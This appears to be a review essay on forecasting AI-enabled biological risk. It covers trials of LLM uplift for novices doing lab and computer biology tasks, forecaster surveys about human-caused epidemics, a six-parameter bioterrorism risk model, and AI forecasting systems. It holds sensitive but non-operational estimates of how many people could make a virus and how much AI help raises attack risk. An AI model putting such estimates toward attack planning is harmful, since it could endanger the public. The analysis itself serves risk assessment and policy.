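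This affects how much credit forecasters deserve for low estimates. Someone who expected few successes because written advice can't replace practical skill would have been close to the result, but partly for the wrong reason. Their next forecast could be badly wrong if newer LLMs give better advice.

### Have later studies found more uplift?

LLMs helped novices much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The LLMs were of the same generation as those in Active Site's trial, so the type of task seems to explain much of the difference. Novices with LLMs did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the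 best results they could from the LLMs.

In this small study, ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, typically one each.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so the novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, which is lower than the headline figure of 4.16. The headline figure may compare odds instead of success rates, since the odds ratio for 5% and 17% is about 3.9. By either measure, this is much stronger evidence of uplift than anything in the laboratory trial, but a forecast of a fourfold benefit could mean very different things without a starting level.

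*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that experience changed how much LLMs helped with cell culture, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so the trial was a weak test of this idea. If the idea is right, trials with novices understate how much LLMs would help a biology graduate.

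Repeating the trial with newer LLMs is more urgent. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, argues that researchers should run such trials about every six months. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some biology benchmarks, and Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people able to run trials well. He also points out that the result settled part of an old argument among experts about how much novices could do without AI.

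No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find greater uplift. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly written questions. As a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the LLM group who requested cloning materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, twice the actual rate. This is probably an upper estimate, for the reason given above, and covers only one of the three core tasks.

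The forecasters expect much less change. After learning the result, they gave a median forecast of 7% for the LLM group if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, which is closer agreement than a trial of this size could check. In a group of 77, only five successes would give a rate in that range, and even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial would produce that result only about 18% of the time.

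They may have moved their forecasts too close to the 2025 result. Both groups had already predicted that AI would match virologists on the VCT years later than it did, and a forecast of 7% leaves little room for the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues describe. But better plans don't help people who then fail to carry them out in the lab, and the internet-only group found virus production even harder than cloning.

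If 6.6% of novices succeed without LLMs, a repeat of the 2025 trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, using the same one-sided standard. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. Giving participants more time might be cheaper than recruiting more people, because if more people in both groups succeeded, the same ratio would be easier to detect.

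## Do new results and discussion bring the two groups' risk forecasts together?

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, showed them each other's predictions and asked them again how likely a human-caused epidemic was in 2028. Sixty-five of the original 77 people replied. Their forecasts fell a little and moved closer together. The trial results probably explain at least part of the fall, but the forecasts may have converged mainly because people had seen each other's answers.

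### How far did the forecasts move?

Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to go up or down, a split this uneven would happen only about 0.6% of the time, so the downward shift is probably real.

The size of the change is less certain. The post by Parry and colleagues gives the first median as 0.3% in the main text but as 0.2% for all 77 people in a footnote, which attributes the difference to the 12 who didn't come back. A change of a tenth of a percentage point doesn't mean much if leaving out 12 people can move the median as much as the trial did.

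The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a lower median forecast, 0.18%, which fell to 0.10%. Six of them (40%) lowered their forecast, the same share as among the other 50. That is a bit odd, because the people who had been most wrong had the most reason to change their minds. Fifteen people are too few to show much, and even they may have expected too much of LLMs. Still, the equal shares are weak evidence that surprise at the result wasn't the only reason forecasts changed.

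A small change in the epidemic forecast seems about right, because the trial tested novices with models from mid-2025, while the forecast is for 2028, and some of the risk comes from accidents in professional laboratories, which don't involve novices. Forecasters cut their estimates of how many novices could complete a virus rescue (making live virus from genetic material) notably more than they cut their estimates of the risk of an epidemic.

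Righetti writes in the post for METR that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But trials may understate what people could do with AI outside a study. For example, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, though pictures may help with troubleshooting. Other developers can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held the novices back. So the 30 people who kept their forecasts weren't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

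### Was it the trial or the other forecasters' answers?

Parry and colleagues suggest that the trial's results and the other forecasters' predictions together led to the greater consensus. Everyone received both at once, so the survey can't show how much each contributed. Some people would probably also have given a different answer three months later even if they had learned nothing new.

Almost three times as many people lowered their forecasts as raised them, which suggests that they were responding to the trial. If they had only been moving towards the group's median, those below it should have raised their forecasts about as often as those above it lowered theirs.

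The trial doesn't explain the narrower spread so easily. In the first survey, the top of the interquartile range (1%) was 200 times the bottom (0.005%), and that ratio would have stayed the same if everyone had cut their forecast by a third. For it to shrink, people at the extremes have to move towards the middle. They might do so on learning that they are outliers, or if the most worried people had been the most wrong about the trial. But in the first survey, people who predicted the trial well differed only slightly in their risk forecasts from people who didn't.

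The organisers could have separated the effect of the trial's results from the effect of seeing other people's answers by sharing the results, collecting an extra round of forecasts, and only then showing the answers. Randomly assigning people to see the results, the answers, both or neither would separate the effects more reliably, but with 65 people that leaves about 16 in each group, which is too few to detect a small effect.

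Forecasters can also converge on a median that is wrong, so agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. The narrowing that Parry and colleagues describe is for the sample as a whole, and it doesn't show that generalists and specialists moved towards each other. The two groups may already have been close, since the Forecasting Research Institute had found similar results for both in the earlier survey.

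### What if a future trial finds more uplift?

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine someone repeating the trial in 2026 with newer models. The table shows how the median risk forecast depended on the result.

| Share of the AI group that finishes all three core tasks | Risk of a human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These forecasts lie close to a straight line:

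risk ≈ 0.19% + 0.022 × success rate

For a success rate of 25%, the formula gives 0.74%, close to the actual 0.7%. Taken literally, it implies that a risk of 0.19% would remain even if no novice could succeed with AI, perhaps from laboratory accidents and skilled attackers. This would explain why a fivefold rise in the success rate only about doubles the risk. But the line is fitted to only three medians, which may come from different people.

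Most forecasters don't expect a result like 25% by 2030. Their median forecasts were 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030, and the middle half of the 2030 forecasts ran from 8% to 15%. On the line above, going from 7% to 11% would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. A repeat that found 25% would therefore be a much bigger shock than the 2025 trial was. Active Site intends to repeat the study, which would also show whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would.

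There is some reason to doubt it. In the first survey, the median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025 and put the risk at 0.3%, but the risk given for an imagined success rate of 25% is 0.7%. These answers are hard to reconcile for someone who hadn't yet seen the 2025 result. They can both make sense for someone who has since learned that only 5% succeeded, because a rise from 5% to 25% in one year would mean that AI was improving very fast.

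### Why was the forecast still 0.3% after AI matched the virologists?

The experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026. SecureBio reported in April 2025 that AI had done so. Active Site first told the Forecasting Research Institute about its trial in August 2025, so the later forecasters made their 0.3% estimate at least four months after SecureBio's report. If the earlier experts were right, the later estimate should have been closer to 1.5%.

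| Assumption | Earlier survey, experts | Later survey, all forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3%, then 0.2% after the trial |
| AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | Already true |
| Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 1.25% | – |
| Half of the AI group finishes the core tasks | – | 1.3% |

The surveys' different definitions of an epidemic can't explain the gap. The later survey also counted epidemics that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised its forecasts. If anything, the real gap is larger than it looks.

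Chance differences in who answered aren't enough to explain the gap either, because at least three quarters of the later forecasters put the risk at 1% or less. The later group might still have been less worried in general, since it consisted of different people and the 1.5% came from experts alone. But when the two surveys asked about what beginners can actually do, the median forecasts were almost the same, at 1.25% and 1.3%. The questions weren't identical, since the trial's core tasks involve a harmless virus, but most of the later forecasters thought success at those tasks would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza. The match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the earlier and later forecasters disagreed about what the virology test means, not about how dangerous capable beginners would be.

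Some of the later forecasters may not have known that AI had matched the virologists, which would be consistent with both surveys having the same starting median. This is plausible for superforecasters and for virologists who don't use LLMs, but less so for the 30 biosecurity experts, because the result was major news in their field. Asking respondents in the next survey whether they had heard of the result could settle this.

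Lower trust in benchmarks is another possible explanation. Hong and colleagues conclude that the trial showed a gap between results on computer-based tests and real-world usefulness. But the forecasters gave their 0.3% before they knew the trial's results, so the trial could explain only the later fall to 0.2%. They also expected LLMs to more than double the novices' success rate, so they probably didn't think the tests were meaningless. They may still have thought that this particular test was less demanding than it sounds.

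If they expected safeguards to keep the risk down, that could explain part of the gap at most. Explaining all of it would require safeguards to cut the risk by four fifths, from 1.5% to 0.3%. Even the demanding package of safeguards in the earlier survey lowered the experts' median forecast by only about two thirds, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Companies had added some protections by late 2025, but nothing close to that package was in force.

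One possible explanation is that the earlier experts took the early success described in the question as a sign that AI as a whole was advancing much faster than they had expected. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel linked faster AI progress with a higher risk of catastrophe.

Here is an imaginary forecaster in early 2025 who can think of two reasons why AI might pass the test early. Either AI is racing ahead in general, which would make the risk 2.5%, or the test is easier than it sounds, which would leave the risk at 0.3%. If the first reason has a 55% chance of being right, the conditional forecast is:

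(0.55 × 2.5%) + (0.45 × 0.3%) ≈ 1.5%

AI then passes the test. The forecaster tries the new model, isn't very impressed, and now gives the first reason only a 5% chance:

(0.05 × 2.5%) + (0.95 × 0.3%) ≈ 0.4%

This person hasn't contradicted the earlier forecast, because "AI passes the test" is a different condition from "AI passes the test and seems otherwise much as expected". The judgement may not have been a good one, though, since AI has kept improving quickly.

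Another possibility is that the experts raised their baseline by an amount that felt right, without thinking hard about it. Several of the thirteen scenarios in the earlier survey raised the median by about the same amount, as one would expect if respondents mostly treated them all as "worse" without judging how much worse each one was. If so, the 1.5% was not a reliable guide to what they would believe later.

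The most likely explanations seem to be that people didn't know about the result or were influenced by what the question implied about AI's pace, perhaps with different explanations for different people. Asking the original experts again would show whether any of them departed from their own conditional forecasts, which two surveys of different samples can't do.

### Can long discussions do more?

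*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a much longer attempt to bring two sides together, on a question where they were much further apart. The XPT's groups had hardly persuaded each other, so the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for a follow-up "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023. The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

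Eleven of the participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and all had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and other specialists whom the organisers expected to give a chance above 10%.

The format addressed some of the complaints about the XPT. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They had to summarise that person's views and then look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

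| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Average at start | Average at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The discussions did less to bring the forecasts together than even this modest convergence suggests. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. The sceptics' forecasts changed little as a group. Their median rose slightly, but their average fell.

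In a final survey, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. They differed more in what they would accept as evidence. The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds.

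One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that settles the matter, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less.

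These results are weak evidence about superforecasters and experts in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. A participant commented on the summary that failing to convince randomly chosen superforecasters would be much stronger evidence against the concerned group's arguments than failing to convince ones picked for their scepticism. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that it is still informative that so many hours of debate didn't persuade them. That seems fair, since the sceptics could have started with low forecasts and raised them by a few points as they learned more.

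The two camps were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause human extinction, a huge loss of population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing.

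The epidemic forecasters had an easier task. Nobody had recruited them for disagreeing, the question was about a single year in the near future, and they received a measured result instead of an argument. They also saw each other's answers, which may have mattered more than one would expect. In the AI project, one of the most informative cruxes for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would signal important new information, not because people want to conform. If the epidemic forecasters thought the same way, it was reasonable for them to move towards each other, provided the others knew something they didn't.

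## Can generalists combine estimates from several fields into one figure for risk?

A forecast of human-caused epidemics combines judgements about biology, AI, terrorism and policing, and hardly anyone knows all four fields well. A person or panel has to act as the integrator, combining evidence from these fields into one estimate. The integrator has to judge how good each field's evidence is and notice when one quantity depends on another. The result should include both a single figure and a distribution, which shows how likely each possible level of risk is.

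Generalists have some of the right skills for combining estimates from several fields. But when superforecasters and experts reviewed the same detailed model in 2025, the two groups gave similar answers, and answers varied far more within each group than between them.

### A model with six parameters

Righetti's model of bioterrorism, published in 2025 by the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, is a good example of how to combine estimates because it sets out every step. It covers attacks by individuals or groups of up to five, and defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the surveys.

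| Parameter | Main field | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with the relevant education and money | Education and income statistics | High |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Virology and laboratory biology | Low |
| Share of those who would overcome the obstacles outside it | Security and policing | Medium |
| Share who would try in a given year | Terrorism research | Low |
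| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Virology and epidemiology | Low |
| Deaths if it does | History of epidemics | High |

The ratings in the last column are Righetti's. A virologist might be able to assess two of the six parameters. Machine learning isn't in the table, but the integrator needs to understand it to judge how much AI will change people's chances of success.

### Do the numbers multiply out?

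The model has three groups: people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and others. The table gives the central values, with the value with AI help in brackets where it differs. The last two rows are the products.

| | Biology doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% (40%) | 1% (11%) | 0.1% (1%) |
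| Would succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk without AI help | 0.121% | 0.031% | 0.010% |
| Yearly risk with AI help | 0.241% | 0.686% | 0.208% |

For the people with doctorates and no AI help, the calculation is:

150,000 × 20% × 67% × (0.3 ÷ 1,000,000) × 20% ≈ 0.12%

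Adding up the groups gives 0.16% a year without AI help and 1.1% with it. These figures are close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti reports from a simulation.

The calculation only works if the third row is the share of people who succeed, but Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The detailed section on this parameter gives almost the same numbers (65%, 26% and 26%) as success rates, so the label must be a mistake. Read literally, the label would mean that trained biologists get caught more often than novices, and the yearly risk would be 0.18% without AI help and 2.7% with it. Someone who checked only the first figure would hardly notice the error, but the second is more than twice what it should be.

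Catching an error like this takes arithmetic and no virology, so a generalist could do it as well as anyone.

In the table, people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, but science graduates account for 60% of it with AI. To estimate the risk without AI, the integrator therefore needs a specialist who knows what trained biologists can do, while the estimate with AI requires one who knows what beginners can do.

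Nearly half of the increase comes from terrorism research, not biology. Righetti assumes that AI help would double the share of graduates and others who attempt an attack, since an easier attack might tempt more people. Without that doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. One reviewer considered the same change but decided it was "too speculative", and two others raised the point.

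### Weighing evidence that disagrees

The share of people who would try is probably the hardest parameter to estimate. Righetti compared several ways to estimate it. Past attempts to get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Other kinds of rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, suggested about 0.1 per million people. Answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey on AI and biological risk ranged from about 0.01 to 100.

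Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question, so he gave the survey less weight and settled on 0.03. Giving the survey less weight seems right. At 100 per million, the 52,000 capable graduates in the model would carry out about five attacks a year, one of which would become an epidemic, and nothing like that has happened. An integrator can use this check to rule out the highest answers without knowing why anyone becomes a terrorist. The check doesn't help them choose between 0.01 and 0.1, since both fit a record with no such epidemics.

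Estimates of success in the laboratory also differ. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of making a virus. The survey's answers imply a chance of about 11% for people with biology doctorates. Part of the gap is probably because the survey-based figure counts people who give up early. Righetti chose 20%, which is closer to the survey-based figure.

More data would help, but there are limits to what anyone can measure. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) pointed out that biological data are uncertain and that laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. Both make it hard to measure how much AI adds to the risk, or to agree on a baseline for comparison.

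### When one quantity depends on another

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Someone who manages to make a virus is probably unusually able and determined, and so more likely than the average person to get past the later obstacles. Using average success rates at every step makes the total too low, as it would have for the three core tasks in Active Site's trial.

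Righetti writes that the evidence suggests about 20% of novices in general would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, but that 50% is a better figure for novices who have already succeeded inside it. The model's tables use 26%, and it isn't clear which value Righetti meant to use. With 50%, the yearly risk would be 0.20% without AI help and 2.0% with it, so this adjustment could nearly double the estimate of risk with AI help.

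AI complicates the adjustment. If a model helps many ordinary people succeed in the laboratory, success there no longer shows that they are unusually able. Righetti assumes that this effect roughly cancels out the help AI would give with planning, and so leaves the success rate outside the laboratory unchanged.

Success in the laboratory also depends on how long someone keeps trying. The median survey respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of succeeding after three months and 7% after a year. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. If that is right, then on the survey's figures, 63% of the graduates who succeed would be those who keep trying for at least a year. A biologist can estimate how the chance of success rises with time, but judging how long terrorists persist requires different expertise.

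The links between parameters can matter more than any single parameter. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When only the share of graduates who try was raised, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which quantities affect which others, with a probability attached to each combination of their values. Bayesian methods also give a rule for combining expert judgement with new evidence, such as a laboratory trial. Righetti made the adjustments by judgement instead, to keep the model simple. A network would make these adjustments easier to see, but someone would still have to estimate the strength of each link. No specialist's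 field covers the link between laboratory skill and skill at avoiding the police, which is one of the better arguments for giving the job to a generalist.

### Which single figure should an integrator give?

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations. Each one drew a value for every parameter from that parameter's range and multiplied the values together. The median result was 0.15%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 1.4%.

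The median is a reasonable summary of the simulations, but it isn't the probability of an epidemic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the yearly risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 3%. The median is 0.1%, but the overall probability is the mean:

(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 3%) = 0.39%

The mean can be much higher than the median when the range is this wide. If the simulated risks roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is:

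mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(top of the 90% range ÷ bottom) ÷ 3.29

This gives about 0.35% without AI help and 2.6% with it, more than twice the medians. AI help still raises the risk about sevenfold, but anyone comparing the risk with other dangers, or with the cost of a safeguard, should use the higher figures.

Rare disasters can likewise account for most expected deaths. The instructions to reviewers give the example of an event with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. Expected deaths are just over a million (the instructions mistakenly give 1.4 million). The worst case accounts for 96% of them, so someone who considered only the likelier outcomes would miss almost all of the expected harm.

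One figure for all biological risk would also need estimates for accidents, larger groups and states, which this model leaves out.

### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti deliberately invited experts with differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given good answers in its earlier survey, so they were generalists who already knew something about the subject. Righetti advised reviewers to spend about five hours on the review, and paid the experts $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400 each.

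Each reviewer gave a range for every parameter and every group of people, saw the estimate the model calculated from those ranges, and then gave a final estimate that could differ from it. Reviewers later saw a summary of everyone's answers and could change their own.

| Median estimate of the yearly risk | Without AI help | With AI help | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 times |
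| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 times |
| The six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 times |

The median for all the reviewers must lie between the two groups' medians, so the superforecasters' median without AI help was probably about 0.1% or lower. Small differences like these mean little with five or six people in a group. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap, and the uncertainty within each group was much larger than the gap between the two groups.

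The clearest difference was over how many people would try. The superforecasters' median range for science graduates was 0.01 to 1 per million a year, about three times as high as Righetti's. Since their overall risk estimate was no higher than the experts', they must have given lower values elsewhere or moved away from the model's answer at the end. They did think there were fewer people in the "others" group, 60 to 250 million compared with Righetti's 100 to 400 million. The experts gave those people a lower chance of getting past the obstacles outside the laboratory, 5.5% to 40% compared with 10% to 70%.

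Reviewers in both groups also rejected the assumption that every attack is equally likely to cause an epidemic, whoever carries it out. If the chance of an epidemic were 20% for attacks by people with biology doctorates but only 5% for attacks by everyone else, AI would raise the yearly risk from 0.13% to 0.46%, a factor of about 3.5 instead of seven. That is close to the increase the six experts expected, although the medians don't show whether this was their reason.

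The reviewers also had difficulty with the dependence between steps. One wrote that success inside the laboratory and success outside it were "too intertwined" to estimate separately. Another worried that the process would compound errors, and admitted losing track of their own views while working through it.

### Is the agreement real?

All the reviewers had read Righetti's draft, including the estimates and the reasons for them. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. The reviewers also had little time to form their own views. The instructions allowed two to four hours for the main part, in which they gave ranges for six parameters for each of three groups of people. That is about ten minutes per range, including time to read the evidence.

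Anchoring could also explain why the experts and superforecasters agreed, since both groups saw the same numbers. The review is therefore decent evidence that Righetti's estimates don't look absurd to well-informed people, but weak evidence that either group would have reached them without seeing them first. The reviewers made quick "flash" estimates before reading the evidence on each parameter, so comparing those with their final answers would give a rough idea of how far the draft moved them.

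The institute's larger survey is a better check because its respondents hadn't seen the model. In the comparison Righetti considers closest, the survey's estimate rises from 0.3% without AI to about 2% with it, and both figures are roughly double the model's. The survey also counted laboratory accidents, which could explain its higher baseline. Righetti didn't know about the survey's 0.3% figure when making the baseline estimate, but had used the survey's answers on individual parameters, so the two estimates aren't fully independent.

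### What generalists can add

No specialist is an expert in every field that the total risk depends on. A virologist who gives one figure for it is guessing about terrorism and policing, just as a terrorism researcher would be guessing about virology. Generalists are guessing about all of it, but they may be more aware that they are guessing, and they have practice at giving probabilities for things they have only read about.

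Generalists are also used to checking whether numbers fit together. The XPT's biorisk experts gave forecasts for large biological attacks that were hard to reconcile with their overall forecasts for engineered pathogens. A model like Righetti's makes such inconsistencies much harder to miss.

Superforecasters' predictions for the laboratory trial were closer to the result than the specialists' were, even though the question was about biology. That is encouraging, but Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. The forecasters also had to predict only one parameter, and producing a single figure for risk requires combining several.

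### What generalists may miss

Superforecasters expected AI to match virologists years later than it did. A model like Righetti's partly avoids this problem by asking what the risk would be if AI reached a certain level, without saying when. But anyone who wants one figure for a particular year has to put the timing back in. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of having reached that level would combine the two estimates as:

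(0.8 × 0.16%) + (0.2 × 1.1%) ≈ 0.35%

With an 80% chance, the answer would be 0.9%. Experts made the same mistake about timing, so the mistake is a reason to ask people who follow AI closely, not a reason to prefer biologists.

More seriously, a generalist may not notice when a specialist is wrong. A generalist would probably have accepted the first explanation of why novices failed at cloning in the laboratory trial, because it fit the numbers. Specialists had to read the notebooks to find out how much bad advice had mattered.

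Asking several specialists helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. The survey's respondents were split on whether a virus that could cause an epidemic was already known, with many answers near the top of the scale and many near the bottom. Some had misunderstood the question, and Righetti gave the answers little weight. The median of answers split this way would be a value that hardly anyone believed. An integrator who knows the subject can ask why the two groups disagree. Without that knowledge, the integrator can only keep both possibilities in the distribution.

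### Evidence that specialists can't share

Some of the evidence is an information hazard, which makes the generalist's job harder. Williams explains that the XPT's organisers collected forecasts on the worst pathogen outcomes without asking for reasons, so generalists and experts couldn't learn from each other on the questions where they disagreed most.

Righetti's model has the same problem. Its estimate of a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations with experts. The published version leaves out much of the reasoning but gives three component probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%. Their product is 16%, which Righetti rounds to about 20%. Using 16% would lower the estimated risk with AI help from 1.1% to 0.9%. A generalist can find that difference but can't check whether the 40% is right.

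Secret evidence can also make a median misleading. The survey asked how likely science graduates were to get past one of the controls on biological materials. The median expert put the chance at about 10% even without compulsory screening, but a large cluster gave far higher answers, and some cited private tests of the controls. The best-informed experts may therefore have been in the minority. Partly for this reason, Righetti treated the survey's estimate as a lower limit, which a superforecaster who saw only the median would have had no reason to do.

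The public record of past attempts also has gaps, though government agencies can see some of the missing cases. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year there intend to use it, over 30 times the public figure. Superforecasters are normally good at starting from the historical record, but doing so here could make their estimates much too low.

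One solution is to vet a few generalists and show them the sensitive evidence in private. Another is for specialists to share only their probabilities. Sharing only probabilities is safer, but the generalists then can't judge how good the specialists' reasons are, which is much of the purpose of having generalists combine the estimates.

### Other ways to divide the work

In one design, each specialist gives a range only for the parameters in their own field. The generalists question these estimates, look for dependence between the parameters and combine the ranges into one figure. Studies of this kind often use the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes as repeated rounds of estimates, anonymous feedback and controlled discussion.

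*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models cyberattack risk in a similar way, splitting it into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these quantities in one scenario, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and estimated again. A simulation then combined each expert's ranges into a distribution for the total.

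The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. This is consistent with biological risk, where one of the largest uncertainties is how many people would attempt an attack. The disagreement also suggests that careful procedure can't make up for missing evidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. For now, the main benefit may be that people can see exactly where they disagree.

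However, the cyber experts all came from one broad field. A biological version would need separate panels for virology, terrorism and policing, and each panel would have to know the others' assumptions. If the security specialists imagined an average graduate while the biologists imagined an exceptional one, the combined figure would be wrong even if each panel's estimate was right for the graduate it had in mind.

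Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. For each test question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one answer fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest, and one above the highest. An expert with eight answers outside the range from lowest to highest is badly overconfident. The method also rewards narrow ranges, and experts whose calibration is poor enough can get no weight.

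Weighting forecasters by how well they answer questions avoids having to choose between superforecasters and specialists. Parry and colleagues did something a little like this when they looked separately at the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. That group's median estimate of the risk for 2028 was lower than the whole group's, so the choice of weights would have made some difference.

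Suitable questions for testing people's judgement are hard to find. Trials and experiments can provide answers about laboratory success, but nobody knows the true answer to anything very close to "how many people would try to start an epidemic?" Doing well on questions about laboratory work may be weak evidence of good judgement about terrorists. It would therefore be better to give each person a separate weight for each parameter than one weight for the total.

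Someone trained in both virology and machine learning could spot errors that a generalist would miss and wouldn't need another specialist to explain them. But such people are rare. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) mention the lack of experts in both AI and a particular area of risk as a problem for their method, which they intend to cover biological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Knowing two fields also isn't enough when an estimate draws on six. One of Righetti's reviewers had a doctorate in biochemistry and had built a homeland security consultancy, an unusually good combination for this subject, but one that doesn't include machine learning. A panel of only such people would also be small, so one person's mistake could change the result a lot.

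Dividing the work between specialists and generalists, and using test questions for parameters where these exist, seems the best of these designs. People who know two fields would be most useful for checking the links between them. The generalists should record every adjustment and show it to the specialists on both sides of the link. In Righetti's model, choosing 50% instead of 26% for one success rate raises the risk with AI help from 1.1% to 2.0%, which is more than the difference between the reviewers' median and Righetti's own.

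## Can AI forecasters do the generalists' work?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as top human forecasters in contests with ordinary questions about news and economic data. It is much less clear that they can judge the risk of a human-caused epidemic, because the contest results provide little evidence of how well they make conditional forecasts or predict very rare events.

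### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually an LLM inside a "scaffold", a program that lets it search for information and guides it through the steps of making a forecast. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how a leading system, made by the company Cassi AI, does this:

1. The system splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
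2. It collects sources and filters them for relevance and recency.
3. Several models make forecasts from this material.
4. Another LLM analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems at forecasting.

Adding more models to a team doesn't always improve its forecasts. In a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots almost tied with professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots did much worse.

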